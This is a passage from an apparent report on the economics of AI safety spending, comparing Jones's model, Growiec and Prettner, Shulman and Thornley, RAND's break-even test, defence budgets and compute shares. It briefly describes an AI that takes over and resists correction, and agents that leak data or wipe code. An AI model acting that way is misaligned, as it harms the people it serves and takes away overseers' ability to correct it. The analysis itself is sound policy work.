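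Jones's risk function may also understate what small budgets can achieve. In it, the first billion dollars does hardly more good than the hundredth billion, whereas a new field usually has some cheap and valuable work still to be done. The short calculation instead uses a constant elasticity, so 1 percent more spending always lowers the risk by the same percentage. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion then helps as much as going from $100 billion to $200 billion, which makes the first few billion extremely productive. That is why the corrected short calculation gives $59 billion a year and the corrected model gives zero, even though both start from a 1 percent risk. Evidence on what the next few billion dollars would achieve would do more to settle how much to spend than a better estimate of what all of GDP would achieve.

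The ranges in the simulations also exclude the possibility that spending makes things worse. People in the field often accuse each other of increasing the risk with badly planned projects, and another commenter on the forum post worried that a sudden $100 billion a year might do more harm than good, depending on who was in charge of it. This could happen if, for example, safety research also greatly advanced AI capabilities. A model that allowed for harm would give a lower average for the best amount to spend, and more runs in which that amount is zero.

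In public, Jones has often asked for less than his model's results would support. He told the San Francisco audience that one could "easily justify" $100 billion a year, about 0.3 percent of GDP, and repeated the figure in 2026. He guessed that the world was then spending perhaps $1 billion, which would mean safety was underfunded by a factor of 100. Adding Anthropic's estimated safety compute to what governments and foundations spend in 2026 reduces that factor to between 30 and 50, and including other companies' spending would reduce it further. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is, but that it is "way bigger than anything we’re spending now".

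A request for $100 billion a year is easier to meet than one for $330 billion, but within the model it isn't much easier to justify. With the units corrected, $100 billion is the best amount if the risk is 2.4 percent, and $330 billion is best if it is 2.6 percent. The smaller sum has a clearer advantage outside the model. Over ten years it would have to lower the risk by only 0.03 percentage points to pay for itself, and it is more likely to go to the most useful projects.

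When asked whether there was $100 billion worth of things to buy, Jones replied, "Clearly, I don’t know." He suggested more computing power for safety research and more work on narrow AI systems, such as those that predict protein shapes, which could help cure diseases without the dangers of a general intelligence. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprinted New York Times column, guessed that the money would go to top computer scientists, computing power, and lawyers and diplomats to negotiate treaties. Salaries and treaties could hardly use up 1 percent of GDP, so most of the money would have to go to computing.

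The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Jones present the paper, doubts that research is the main option. He wrote in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. Lashkari pointed out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI develops, so it is hard to separate safety spending from the choice of how much AI to build.

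If they are right, the main drawback of safety work is that it delays AI's benefits, and Jones's earlier work suggests that this loss could be very large. In a 2024 paper, he asked what chance of extinction people would accept in return for economic growth of 10 percent a year. Fairly cautious people would accept only about half a percent. If AI also halved the death rate from everything else, the same people would accept a chance of about one in four, because their risk of dying from other causes would fall. A slowdown that delayed those cures would therefore mean more deaths as well as lost income, and the spending model leaves out these losses.

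## Two more cost-benefit cases: Growiec and Prettner, Shulman and Thornley

Two other pairs of researchers have used the value of human life to argue for more safety spending, but their figures differ widely. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that people would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to remove even a small risk from advanced AI. In the United States that is about 7 percent of GDP, or $2.3 trillion a year. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary government rules justify spending $400 billion over ten years on preventing global catastrophes. At most $10 billion of that, or $1 billion a year, would go to AI.

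The gap is large mainly because the 10 percent is the most people would pay for a guaranteed way to eliminate the risk, while the $10 billion is a rough estimate of what a list of projects would cost.

### A planner who must decide whether to build advanced AI

Growiec and Prettner start with the chance, p1, that someone builds "transformative AI", which can do every economically valuable task better than people. With probability p2 it then takes over, meaning that it makes the important decisions and people can no longer intervene. With probability p3 its goals conflict with human welfare and everyone dies at once. If its goals are good at first, there is still a chance, p4, that it resists correction when circumstances change, and everyone dies later. The total chance of catastrophe is

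p(doom) = p1·p2·[p3 + (1 − p3)·p4]

Nobody seems to have asked experts for these four numbers separately. The economists chose sets of numbers that roughly match well-known people's overall estimates. For Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who puts the risk below 0.01 percent, they use 0.5 for p1 and 0.01 for each of the other three.

In their model, the economy grows by 1.75 percent a year without a takeover. After a takeover by a well-behaved AI, it might grow by 20 to 30 percent a year, because machines can build more machines. They also test growth rates from 5 to 40 percent. They assume that such fast growth requires a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise limit it. If people could stay in charge and still get much of the growth, they would have less reason to accept the risk.

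An imaginary planner weighs these outcomes on everyone's behalf. The planner discounts the future by between 0.2 and 5 percent a year and values consumption as

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

Here C is consumption divided by the consumption level at which life is no better than death, and θ is the same curvature parameter as in Jones's model. When θ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C. If θ is above 1, there is a limit to how good life can get, however rich people become. Explosive growth is worth much more when θ is 1 or below, because that limit disappears.

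With a 3 percent discount rate, a planner with θ = 1 would accept up to a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction in return for 30 percent growth. With θ = 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the limit is 0.28 percent. They conclude that nobody should build such an AI unless it is almost completely safe.

The limit falls so steeply partly because of how they set the starting level of consumption. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. For an average American, that level would be a little over a dollar a year. With θ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a summary for non-economists of Jones's 2024 paper of that name, puts it at about six years, based on surveys. The last column below shows the limits recalculated with that figure.

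| θ | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest acceptable risk, published | Highest acceptable risk if a year of life is worth six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

A planner who would accept a 16 percent chance of extinction is much less cautious than the one in the paper. The steep fall in the published column is therefore weak evidence of how cautious real people would be.

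### Where the 10 percent comes from

Growiec and Prettner then suppose that nobody can stop AI development, and ask how much the planner would pay to make it safe. They report payments only for θ = 1, because a planner with a higher θ would either refuse to build the AI or give up almost all consumption. For the low-risk case, they set p3 and p4 to 1 percent each and assume that the delayed extinction comes 50 years after the takeover.

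When θ = 1, the planner's average discounted welfare in a safe future is the logarithm of 47,000 plus the growth rate divided by the discount rate. The first term is 10.8 and the second is 0.30/0.03, or 10, for a total of 20.8. A 1 percent chance of losing all of it immediately lowers expected welfare by 0.208. The 1 percent chance of extinction 50 years later lowers it by another 0.079, for a total loss of 0.287. Giving up a share f of consumption every year reduces welfare by −ln(1 − f), which equals 0.287 when f is 25 percent.

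The share falls to 12 percent if growth and the discount rate are both 5 percent. This is the lowest result in their range, which explains the phrase "at least 10 percent". The highest is 98 percent. If a year of life were worth six years of consumption, the 25 percent result would fall to 20 percent and the minimum to about 7.5 percent.

They are mistaken to present the 10 percent as what even LeCun's estimate would justify. The calculation begins at the moment of takeover, when the remaining risk is about 2 percent. LeCun's estimate is only 0.01 percent because the numbers they chose for him include a 99.5 percent chance of no takeover. Multiplying 0.287 by the 0.5 percent chance of takeover gives 0.0014, so a planner who faced LeCun's risk today would pay about 0.14 percent of consumption a year, even if the takeover were imminent. That is 0.1 percent of US GDP, or $33 billion.

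The argument is stronger for slightly higher estimates of the risk. "Superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, put the risk at 0.38 percent. At that level, the same correction reduces the planner's payment from 94 percent of consumption to about 5 percent, which is still more than $1 trillion a year in the United States.

### Why this is not a spending plan

All of these figures measure willingness to pay for removing the risk entirely. The model doesn't connect spending to risk, so it can't show how much the first $100 billion would reduce the risk, if at all. Growiec and Prettner nevertheless conclude that underinvestment in safety research is "colossal". That follows only if spending can substantially reduce the risk, which they assume without estimating the effect, whereas Jones at least included a guess at it.

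The model can still be used to test a plan that comes with its own estimate of how much risk it would remove. Giving up 1 percent of consumption every year costs the planner 0.01. If the risk is worth 0.287, as in the 2 percent case, the plan needs to remove only 3.5 percent of the risk to be worthwhile. If the risk is 0.01 percent, as LeCun estimates, the same plan would not be worthwhile even if it removed all of the risk.

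The model also has a timing problem. Its payments start at the takeover and continue forever, so they come mostly from a far richer world. But Growiec and Prettner argue that researchers have to solve the safety problem before the takeover, because afterwards the AI won't let anyone change it. The money would then have to come from today's economy over a few years. Imposing the same welfare loss over ten years would take about two thirds of all consumption, far more than any government could collect.

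### The case from ordinary government rules

Shulman and Thornley wanted an argument that governments could use without accepting longtermism, the view that the long-run future of humanity deserves great moral weight. American agencies already approve safety rules when the lives saved, priced at the value of a statistical life, are worth more than the rules cost. Shulman and Thornley apply the same test to measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

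Shulman and Thornley take most of their risk estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. At least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, so an American's chance of dying in one within ten years is about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

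Their package would cost about $320 billion over the decade, which they round up to $400 billion. Pandemic preparedness accounts for $176 billion, and a system that looks for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater for $122 billion. Work on nuclear risk and work on AI would each cost up to $10 billion. They expect the package to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

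| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of a global catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points |
| Fall in each American's chance of death | 0.055 percentage points |
| American deaths avoided, on average | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, discounted at 7 percent for ten years | $646 billion |
| Cost | $400 billion |

The package passes the cost-benefit test, even though Shulman and Thornley chose cautious numbers throughout. The $7 million is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, and 7 percent was the highest discount rate that agencies had to use. About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes even without counting people born later.

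AI accounts for more than half of the risk in this argument but only about 3 percent of the cost. The authors put worldwide spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year, so another $1 billion a year would have been a large increase. Governments and foundations now spend at least that much.

The same rules also apply to larger AI budgets. With the cautious numbers, $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000, or roughly 1/700 of the AI risk for the decade. Jones's 1 percent of GDP, or $3.3 trillion over ten years, would have to lower the chance by half a percentage point, about half of the AI risk. With a more typical $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, it would have to remove about a fifth of the AI risk. Ordinary cost-benefit rules therefore easily justify spending a few billion dollars a year on AI safety,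 but they justify Jones's target only if the spending is very effective.

### Objections

The weakest number is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which is Shulman and Thornley's own judgement. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the claim easier to picture but isn't evidence for it. Their better reply is that the argument leaves a lot of room for error. They think 0.5 percentage points is more likely, and the benefits are then 20 times the cost if the more typical values are used for the other inputs. With those same inputs, the package would pay for itself even if it lowered the risk by only 0.025 percentage points.

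A package can also pass as a whole even if much of it is a waste of money. If half of the $400 billion provided 90 percent of the benefit, that half would return $581 billion, and the other $200 billion would return only $65 billion. A government following the rules would then fund only the first half. Shulman and Thornley point out that one project can reduce the benefit of another. In their example, either of two measures would halve the risk from engineered pathogens, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, but once one is in place, the other removes only 0.25 percentage points. On the more generous assumptions, the worse half of the package would still pass, so the objection matters mainly if the cautious numbers are right.

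The argument is weaker for smaller countries. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, so even if it valued lives as highly as America does, its own citizens would gain only about $129 billion from a $400 billion package. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries could share the cost. This would make even more projects worthwhile, but such agreements are hard to reach, and each country would prefer the others to pay.

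Martin (2015), an economist at the London School of Economics, helped show that simple cost-benefit tests fail when society faces several possible catastrophes. Even if preventing each one is worth the cost, preventing all of them may not be. One reason is that paying to prevent the first catastrophe leaves people poorer, so paying to prevent the next hurts more. This problem hardly affects a package that costs about 0.1 percent of GDP a year. It is serious for proposals to spend 10 percent of consumption on AI alone, because people would also have to pay for protection against pandemics and nuclear war.

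### Counting future generations

How much future generations add to a cost-benefit calculation depends on the discount rate. Federal guidance from 2003 set rates of 3 and 7 percent for agencies to use. A 2023 revision lowered the main rate to 2 percent, falling to 1.1 percent for effects more than a century away, according to the National Law Review. The government withdrew the revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 guidance, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

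The table below shows how the $1.27 trillion benefit changes at these rates. The last column is for a case where the catastrophe is extinction and the government values each of the roughly 3.6 million American births that extinction would prevent every year as much as a living person.

| Discount rate | Benefit in today's money | Increase from counting future births |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $646 billion | 16% |
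| 3% | $945 billion | 36% |
| 2% | $1,042 billion | 55% |
| 1.1% | $1,139 billion | 99% |

At the discount rates now in force, counting future generations would add at most about a third to the benefit, though it would add more if the value of a life rose with incomes. With a 2 percent discount rate and a value of life that grew by 1 percent a year, counting them would more than double the benefit. Replacing 0.1 percentage points with 0.5 would still change the benefit more.

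Without discounting, the total has no limit, and almost any sacrifice today would be justified if it slightly lowered the risk. Shulman and Thornley think this is a reason for governments not to base policy on the interests of future generations. A government that cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk would lose its voters' support. They also argue that such a government would achieve little more than one that used ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the most effective projects already pass that test.

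Shulman and Thornley accept that governments can count what citizens would willingly pay for the sake of future people. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, that would provide $1.65 billion a year for projects such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation. This amount could grow, since politicians can change what voters are willing to pay.

### Why richer societies might spend a larger share

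In some growth models, the right share of GDP for safety rises over time. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes two of them, one by Jones (2016) and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020). In both, inventors can work on ordinary technology, which raises consumption, or on safety technology, which saves lives. As people get richer, society moves inventors towards safety and accepts slower growth.

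This happens because another dollar of consumption matters less to someone who already has a lot, while staying alive matters at least as much as before. In Jones's quick formula from 2025, if the risk and the effectiveness of spending stay the same, the best safety share rises only if the value of life in years of consumption does. For a single year of life, the value is

u(C) / (C·u′(C))

where u′(C) is marginal utility, the enjoyment that one more unit of consumption brings. The value grows without limit if marginal utility at least halves each time consumption doubles, which means that θ is 1 or more. If θ is below 1, it levels off. Suppose a year of life is worth six years of consumption today. After incomes double, it is worth 6.7 years if θ is 1, 9.3 if θ is 1.5, and 13 if θ is 2.

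In Aschenbrenner's model, growth also creates danger. The chance of extinction in a given year is proportional to C^ε·H^(−β), where C is consumption, H is the amount of safety goods, and ε and β measure how strongly each affects the risk. The risk can rise at first, then fall once people are rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth might therefore make extinction less likely overall by shortening the dangerous period. In a later version by Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, humanity survives in the long run only if the share of output that people consume falls towards zero fast enough. Nearly all output would eventually go to safety, though people could still consume more each year if output grew faster than that share fell.

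There is some evidence of such a shift. Clancy notes that health has taken a growing share of research and of total spending, and that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But these trends may have other causes, and people have a stronger motive to buy medical care for themselves than to help pay to protect the whole world. The models also don't give a figure for today. If AI brings wealth and danger at about the same time, people would have to pay for safety before they were rich enough to want to.

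### The inputs that matter most

The next table shows how much each input changes the results. Unless otherwise noted, the figures from Growiec and Prettner's model use a 3 percent discount rate and 30 percent growth, and the payments assume θ = 1 and a 2 percent risk.

| Input | Effect on the answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature, θ | Going from 1 to 1.5 lowers the acceptable risk from 45% to 0.28% | Estimates from everyday economic choices, none involving extinction |
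| Value of a year of life | With θ = 1.5, going from 430 years of consumption to 6 raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 16% | Measured from wages and surveys, for small separate risks |
| Chance of catastrophe | Going from 2% to 0.01% lowers the payment from 25% of consumption to 0.14% | Forecasts only |
| Discount rate | Going from 3% to 1% raises the payment from 25% to 52% | Interest rates are measurable, but the weight on future people is a moral choice |
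| Growth after a takeover | Going from 5% to 40% raises the payment from 15% to 29% | Extrapolated from trends in computing |
| Effect of spending on the risk | Going from 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points multiplies Shulman and Thornley's benefit by five | Not measured |

More forecasting may not settle how likely a catastrophe is. In a tournament that Clancy used to study biological risks, specialists and superforecasters typically spent dozens of hours on the questions and debated each other's answers. He calculates that the specialists' estimate of the yearly risk of extinction was still about 140 times the superforecasters'. No comparable set of forecasts exists for how much a given safety budget would lower the risk from AI, and neither case can show how large the budget should be without that number.

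## RAND's test of a $10 billion national research programme

A $10 billion federal programme of AI safety research could pay for itself even if AI never threatened anyone's survival. If the government spent the money over five years, the research would have to return about $1.6 billion a year for the following decade, through fewer costly accidents or wider use of AI. If AI raised GDP by 1 percent, that return would equal half of 1 percent of the gain. Under less optimistic assumptions about research, the programme would have to return ten times as much.

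RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, used break-even analysis in *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (2026) to examine whether such an investment could be justified across plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. This description comes from a summary on the discussion site Society Speaks, *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026). The thresholds below are not RAND's results, but apply the same method to other published figures and some invented ones.

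### Asking how large the benefit must be

In a break-even analysis, analysts work out the smallest benefit that would cover a project's cost, then judge whether a benefit of that size is believable. This differs from an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which they estimate what the project will achieve and compare that with the cost.

Suppose a town is considering a $1 million flood barrier, and a flood would do $20 million of damage. The barrier pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a flood by 5 percentage points over its lifetime. The town's engineers may not know whether the true reduction is 10 points or 30, but if they are confident that it is more than 5, they know enough to build. If the threshold were 90 points, they could reject the barrier just as confidently. The method is least helpful when the threshold falls within the range of reasonable guesses.

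Federal guidance recommends this kind of test when agencies can't put a number on an important benefit. RAND had already applied similar logic to AI in an October 2025 report on the conditions under which different ways of preventing, limiting and responding to AI risks would be worth their cost.

### Benefits without a catastrophe

The most obvious benefit is fewer accidents. In a separate RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of economic life. Recent examples include AI agents leaking sensitive information and wiping companies' code. In earlier work with David Frelinger, he described plausible incidents costing millions to billions of dollars. Each fell well short of a national catastrophe, but enough of them could offset much of what AI adds to the economy.

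Another possible benefit is wider use of AI. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, cites polling in which only 32 percent of Americans trust AI, and argues that unreliable systems limit beneficial uses as well as creating danger. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) similarly argues that companies scare customers away when they rush untrustworthy models to market.

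The evidence that distrust is slowing AI adoption is mixed. Jackson cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which companies already using AI were giving more workers access to it and moving from trials to full use. Almost a quarter were using AI agents at least moderately, though only one in five had a mature system for governing them. These companies had all adopted AI, so the survey can't show how many others avoided AI because they didn't trust it.

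A single bad accident might matter more than general distrust. Matheny, RAND's president, told a House committee in 2023 that the United States could lose its lead after a major AI accident, much as nuclear accidents set back the acceptance of nuclear power. If AI were adding 1 percent to GDP and an accident wiped out one year of that gain, the loss would be about $330 billion. Ignoring discounting, a $10 billion programme would break even if it lowered the chance of such an accident by 3 percentage points.

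### One threshold, step by step

The calculation below assumes that the government spends $2 billion a year for five years and that the benefits arrive over the following ten years. It uses the two discount rates in the current federal guidance.

| Step | At 7 percent | At 3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Cost in today's money | $8.20 billion | $9.16 billion |
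| Value today of $1 a year in years 6 to 15 | $5.01 | $7.36 |
| Benefit needed in each of those years | $1.64 billion | $1.24 billion |

The last row is the cost in today's money divided by the present value of $1 a year. The higher discount rate makes the programme harder to justify, because the costs come before the benefits. If the programme cost $10 billion a year instead of $10 billion in total, the benefits would have to be five times as large.

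Whether $1.64 billion a year is plausible depends on how much damage AI accidents will do, which nobody knows. A hundred incidents a year costing $100 million each would do $10 billion in damage, and the research would have to prevent about a sixth of it.

This assumes that the research is certain to work and that nobody else would have done it. If it instead had a one in five chance of producing anything useful, and companies would have found half of the useful results anyway, the benefit of a successful programme would have to be ten times as large, or $16.4 billion a year.

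| Yearly damage from AI accidents | Reduction needed if the research is certain to work and wholly additional | Reduction needed with a one in five chance of success and half the results found anyway |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 82% | Impossible |
| $10 billion | 16% | Impossible |
| $50 billion | 3.3% | 33% |
| $200 billion | 0.8% | 8.2% |

Reducing accidents could therefore justify the programme on its own if AI causes damage of around $50 billion a year or more, or if the research is unusually likely to succeed. At $10 billion of damage a year, the programme would need another benefit in the less hopeful case, which could come from wider use of AI. If AI were adding $330 billion a year to the economy, the research would have to raise that gain by 5 percent in the less hopeful case.

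### How the programme could fail

The programme fails the test if it pays for work that would have happened anyway. The think tank Center for a New American Security argues that commercial incentives leave some kinds of research underfunded, even though American companies invested about $109 billion in AI in 2024 (CNAS, 2025). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the slow progress of AI assurance (ways of checking that a system is safe) a market failure that only government can fix at scale. It points out that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) increased the number of biotechnology patents without displacing private investment. That precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because biotechnology companies could use NIH research to develop and sell drugs, while a company that makes its AI less likely to harm strangers may not be able to charge for that.

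The programme also fails if the research succeeds but doesn't prevent accidents. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other, however good the safety devices. Jackson concludes that a lasting strategy depends less on how developers build models than on how and where people use them. If he is right, some of the $10 billion might do more good if spent on backup systems, staff training and emergency planning than on research into the models. Break-even analysis can easily miss this, because it compares the programme with doing nothing. For example, a $10 billion programme that returns $12 billion passes, even if a $1 billion programme would have returned $11 billion.

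The research could also slow AI down. If new tests based on it reduced a $330 billion yearly gain by half of 1 percent, they would cost $1.65 billion a year, and the programme would need twice the benefits to break even.

Finally, other people have to use the results. The federal body closest to this work is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. A research programme that did not publish its findings could still help the government, but most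 of the accidents it might prevent would happen in private companies.

### Compared with estimates based on extinction

The main advantage of the break-even test is that people who disagree about the risk of extinction can still agree on the answer. Someone who puts that risk at 0.01 percent and someone who puts it at 10 percent can look at the same accident records and ask whether research could prevent a sixth of the damage. The inputs will also improve, since each year of AI use adds evidence about what accidents cost.

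Estimates based on catastrophe depend much more on the assumed starting risk. In Gan's model of AI companies' compute, one plan for extra safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent. The plan roughly halves the accumulated hazard in both cases, but it removes 24 percentage points in one and 11 in the other. If it also halved a risk of 1 percent, it would remove only half a point. Under a cost-benefit calculation that valued lives in the usual way, the plan would be worth almost 50 times as much at a starting risk of 75 percent as at 1 percent.

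Leaving out catastrophe may mean ignoring the main reason to spend the money. With Shulman and Thornley's cautious numbers, $10 billion would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000 to pay for itself. At $10 million per life, with no discounting and a catastrophe that kills everyone, the threshold falls to 1 in 340,000. If benefits related to accidents and adoption already covered $6 billion of the cost, 1 in 850,000 would be enough.

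A weakness of the method is that these thresholds are so low that almost any research programme might seem to pass. No experiment could show whether a programme had lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 340,000, left it unchanged or raised it by the same amount. The flood barrier's engineers, by contrast, had some independent reason to believe that it would do better than its threshold. A low threshold for extinction shows only that the stakes are high. The threshold for accidents is harder to meet but more informative, because someone could later check whether a programme had met it.

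In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) would rather estimate the cost of severe AI risks directly. The federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants it to require the same for AI. These prices would also improve the break-even test by replacing invented figures for accident damage with estimates from insurers, who lose money if they are wrong. They would be less useful for the worst cases, since insurers can't pay claims after an extinction and have no reason to charge for one.

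Passing the test also doesn't show that $10 billion is the right amount. As with Shulman and Thornley's package, part of the money might produce most of the benefit, or the programme might be too small to get useful results. To choose a size, the government would have to know how much benefit each further billion adds, which break-even analysis is designed to avoid estimating. The analysis can therefore support a decision to start the programme, but not a spending target like Jones's 1 percent of GDP.

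### What others have asked for, and what Congress provided

The largest well-known request to Congress is for $32 billion a year, mostly for purposes other than safety. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI recommended doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research every year, to $16 billion in the 2025 fiscal year and $32 billion in 2026. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators endorsed the $32 billion in a roadmap for AI policy. The roadmap covered general research, computing facilities and many other uses, and the safety institute was one small item.

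Congress has to appropriate money for a research programme, because neither a roadmap nor a law authorising the programme provides any. The government invested roughly $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. That was about a fifth of the commission's target for that year and a tenth of the $32 billion. The spending can't be credited to the roadmap, because the government was already funding AI research before the senators wrote it.

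Past grants give a rough idea of how much of the $32 billion might have gone to safety. *Trust Issues*, a Federation of American Scientists analysis of AI funding at the National Science Foundation, found that about 6 percent went to robustness (keeping systems reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions) and about 2 percent to interpretability. At those shares, $32 billion would include about $2.6 billion a year for the two fields, and $3.3 billion would include about $260 million. The shares come from older grants by one agency, and some robustness work has little to do with advanced AI, so a strict count would be lower. Still, the roadmap at full size could have included a safety programme of $2 billion a year without making safety its main purpose.

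Smaller requests are more specific. The New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, recommended $1.5 billion over five years for "neuro-symbolic" research, which combines machine learning with explicit rules and logic. It argued that the most versatile forms of machine learning aren't reliable enough for the most sensitive uses. The plan would spend $300 million a year on a single technical approach, whereas a broader programme could drop an approach that failed. Like the senators' $32 billion, the $1.5 billion is a recommendation and shouldn't be counted as spending.

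A proposed National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security would be a dedicated federal institution for this kind of work. The small size of the existing Commerce Department division, which ABC News calls "tiny", supports creating one. But an agency's budget and a research programme's budget pay for different things. An agency needs money every year for staff who can test models, while much of a research programme's money goes to universities and other outside groups. Adding the two budgets together would also count some money twice if the agency ran the programme.

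The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a research programme on interpretability, AI control and resistance to attack, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DARPA (2026) has since published a list of research challenges, based partly on a January workshop with eight leading AI companies. The agency hopes that a focus on security and reliability will steer the wider field towards work that national security also needs. The list does not provide funding, though it makes an appropriation easier to spend well.

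Raising $2 billion a year need not be difficult. Jones suggested to Gilson that a tax on graphics processing units, the chips used for AI, could fund safety research. If half of the $581 billion that Goldman Sachs expects the United States to invest in AI in 2026 is spent on chips, a tax of about 0.7 percent would pay for the programme. Revenue would rise with AI investment, although companies might avoid some of the tax by building abroad.

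### The comparison with defence

Supporters of more safety spending sometimes appeal to consistency instead of calculating a benefit. The United States spends about $800 billion a year on its military, largely to guard against dangers that may never arrive. They usually put spending on alignment research at less than $0.1 billion. If an AI catastrophe is about as likely as a major war, and at least as bad, a ratio of more than 8,000 to 1 looks hard to defend.

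The smaller number is out of date as a measure of all AI safety work. Governments and foundations are spending $1 billion to $2 billion on it in 2026, which lowers the ratio to between 400 and 800 to 1. Part of that money is for evaluations and policy work rather than alignment research, and most of it comes from private donors, so the original ratio may still be fair for the US government's own spending.

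*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports a survey of national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey. The result suggests that treating AI as a security problem isn't eccentric, but experts who find the risk intolerable may still doubt that research would reduce it.

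The comparison with military spending leaves out how much the money reduces each danger. Two equally serious dangers can deserve very different budgets if money reduces one and hardly affects the other. At $10 million per life, $800 billion a year of military spending breaks even if it lowers every American's yearly chance of death by about 1 in 4,250. The real threshold is lower, because the military also deters smaller wars, protects allies and trade, and responds to disasters. Spending the same amount on AI safety would have to achieve the same 1 in 4,250 reduction, and nobody has shown that it could.

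The average return on the military's $800 billion is also a poor guide to the return on another $2 billion, because most of that money maintains existing forces. It is more useful to compare small changes. Moving $2 billion a year from defence to AI safety would cut the military budget by a quarter of 1 percent and double or triple what governments and foundations now spend on safety. The money would quite plausibly do more good there, at least if the field could use it. But this is an argument for a modest transfer, and it gets weaker with each further billion.

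Comparing budgets can show that the country can afford a programme, and it can be used to press politicians on why one danger gets so much more than another, but it can't show which budget is wrong. A critic of military spending could accept the argument and conclude that defence should shrink. The result also depends on which budget is chosen for comparison. Someone who took Chevalier's $3 billion total for asteroid defence as the standard could conclude that AI safety already gets plenty.

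## Fixed shares of company budgets: a third of research, or a minimum of compute

Some researchers would set safety spending as a share of what AI companies already spend, rather than as a fixed sum or a share of GDP. The best-known figure is a third of research budgets. Several proposals from 2026 use shares of compute, which outsiders could check more easily than a budget. Either a third of research compute or the highest proposed minimum would require Anthropic to do roughly $6 billion to $8 billion of safety research in 2026, more than five times what it seems to do now. The proposals differ much more in how much capability research they would allow.

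### The call for a third

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. Its 25 authors included several of the best-known people in the field, and *Science* published it in May 2024.

They didn't derive the third from a model. The only reason they gave for it is that it would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", which is only loosely true. If the rest of the budget goes to capability research, a third for safety means one dollar for every two spent on making models more capable.

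They argued more broadly that the field was badly out of balance, citing an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. They also argued that problems such as getting a model to answer honestly don't go away when companies train bigger models, and that more research might well make progress because so few people had worked on many of these problems. They conceded that nobody knows if technical work can solve them in time. These are good reasons to spend far more than 3 percent, but they support a fifth or a half about as well as a third.

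The third also covers more than AI safety in the strict sense. The proposal's list of research areas includes interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities, but also reducing bias and building defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological attacks and propaganda. A company that counted all of this work would be closer to spending a third than its safety team's budget suggests.

No leading developer has reported a share near a third. Anthropic would have to raise its 6 percent of research compute more than fivefold, which in 2026 would mean spending $5.7–8.0 billion instead of an estimated $1.0–1.4 billion. OpenAI pledged a fifth in 2023, but only of the compute it had at the time. Public funders would need less money to comply, since a third of the $3.3 billion that the US government invested in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year is $1.1 billion.

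### Minimum shares of compute

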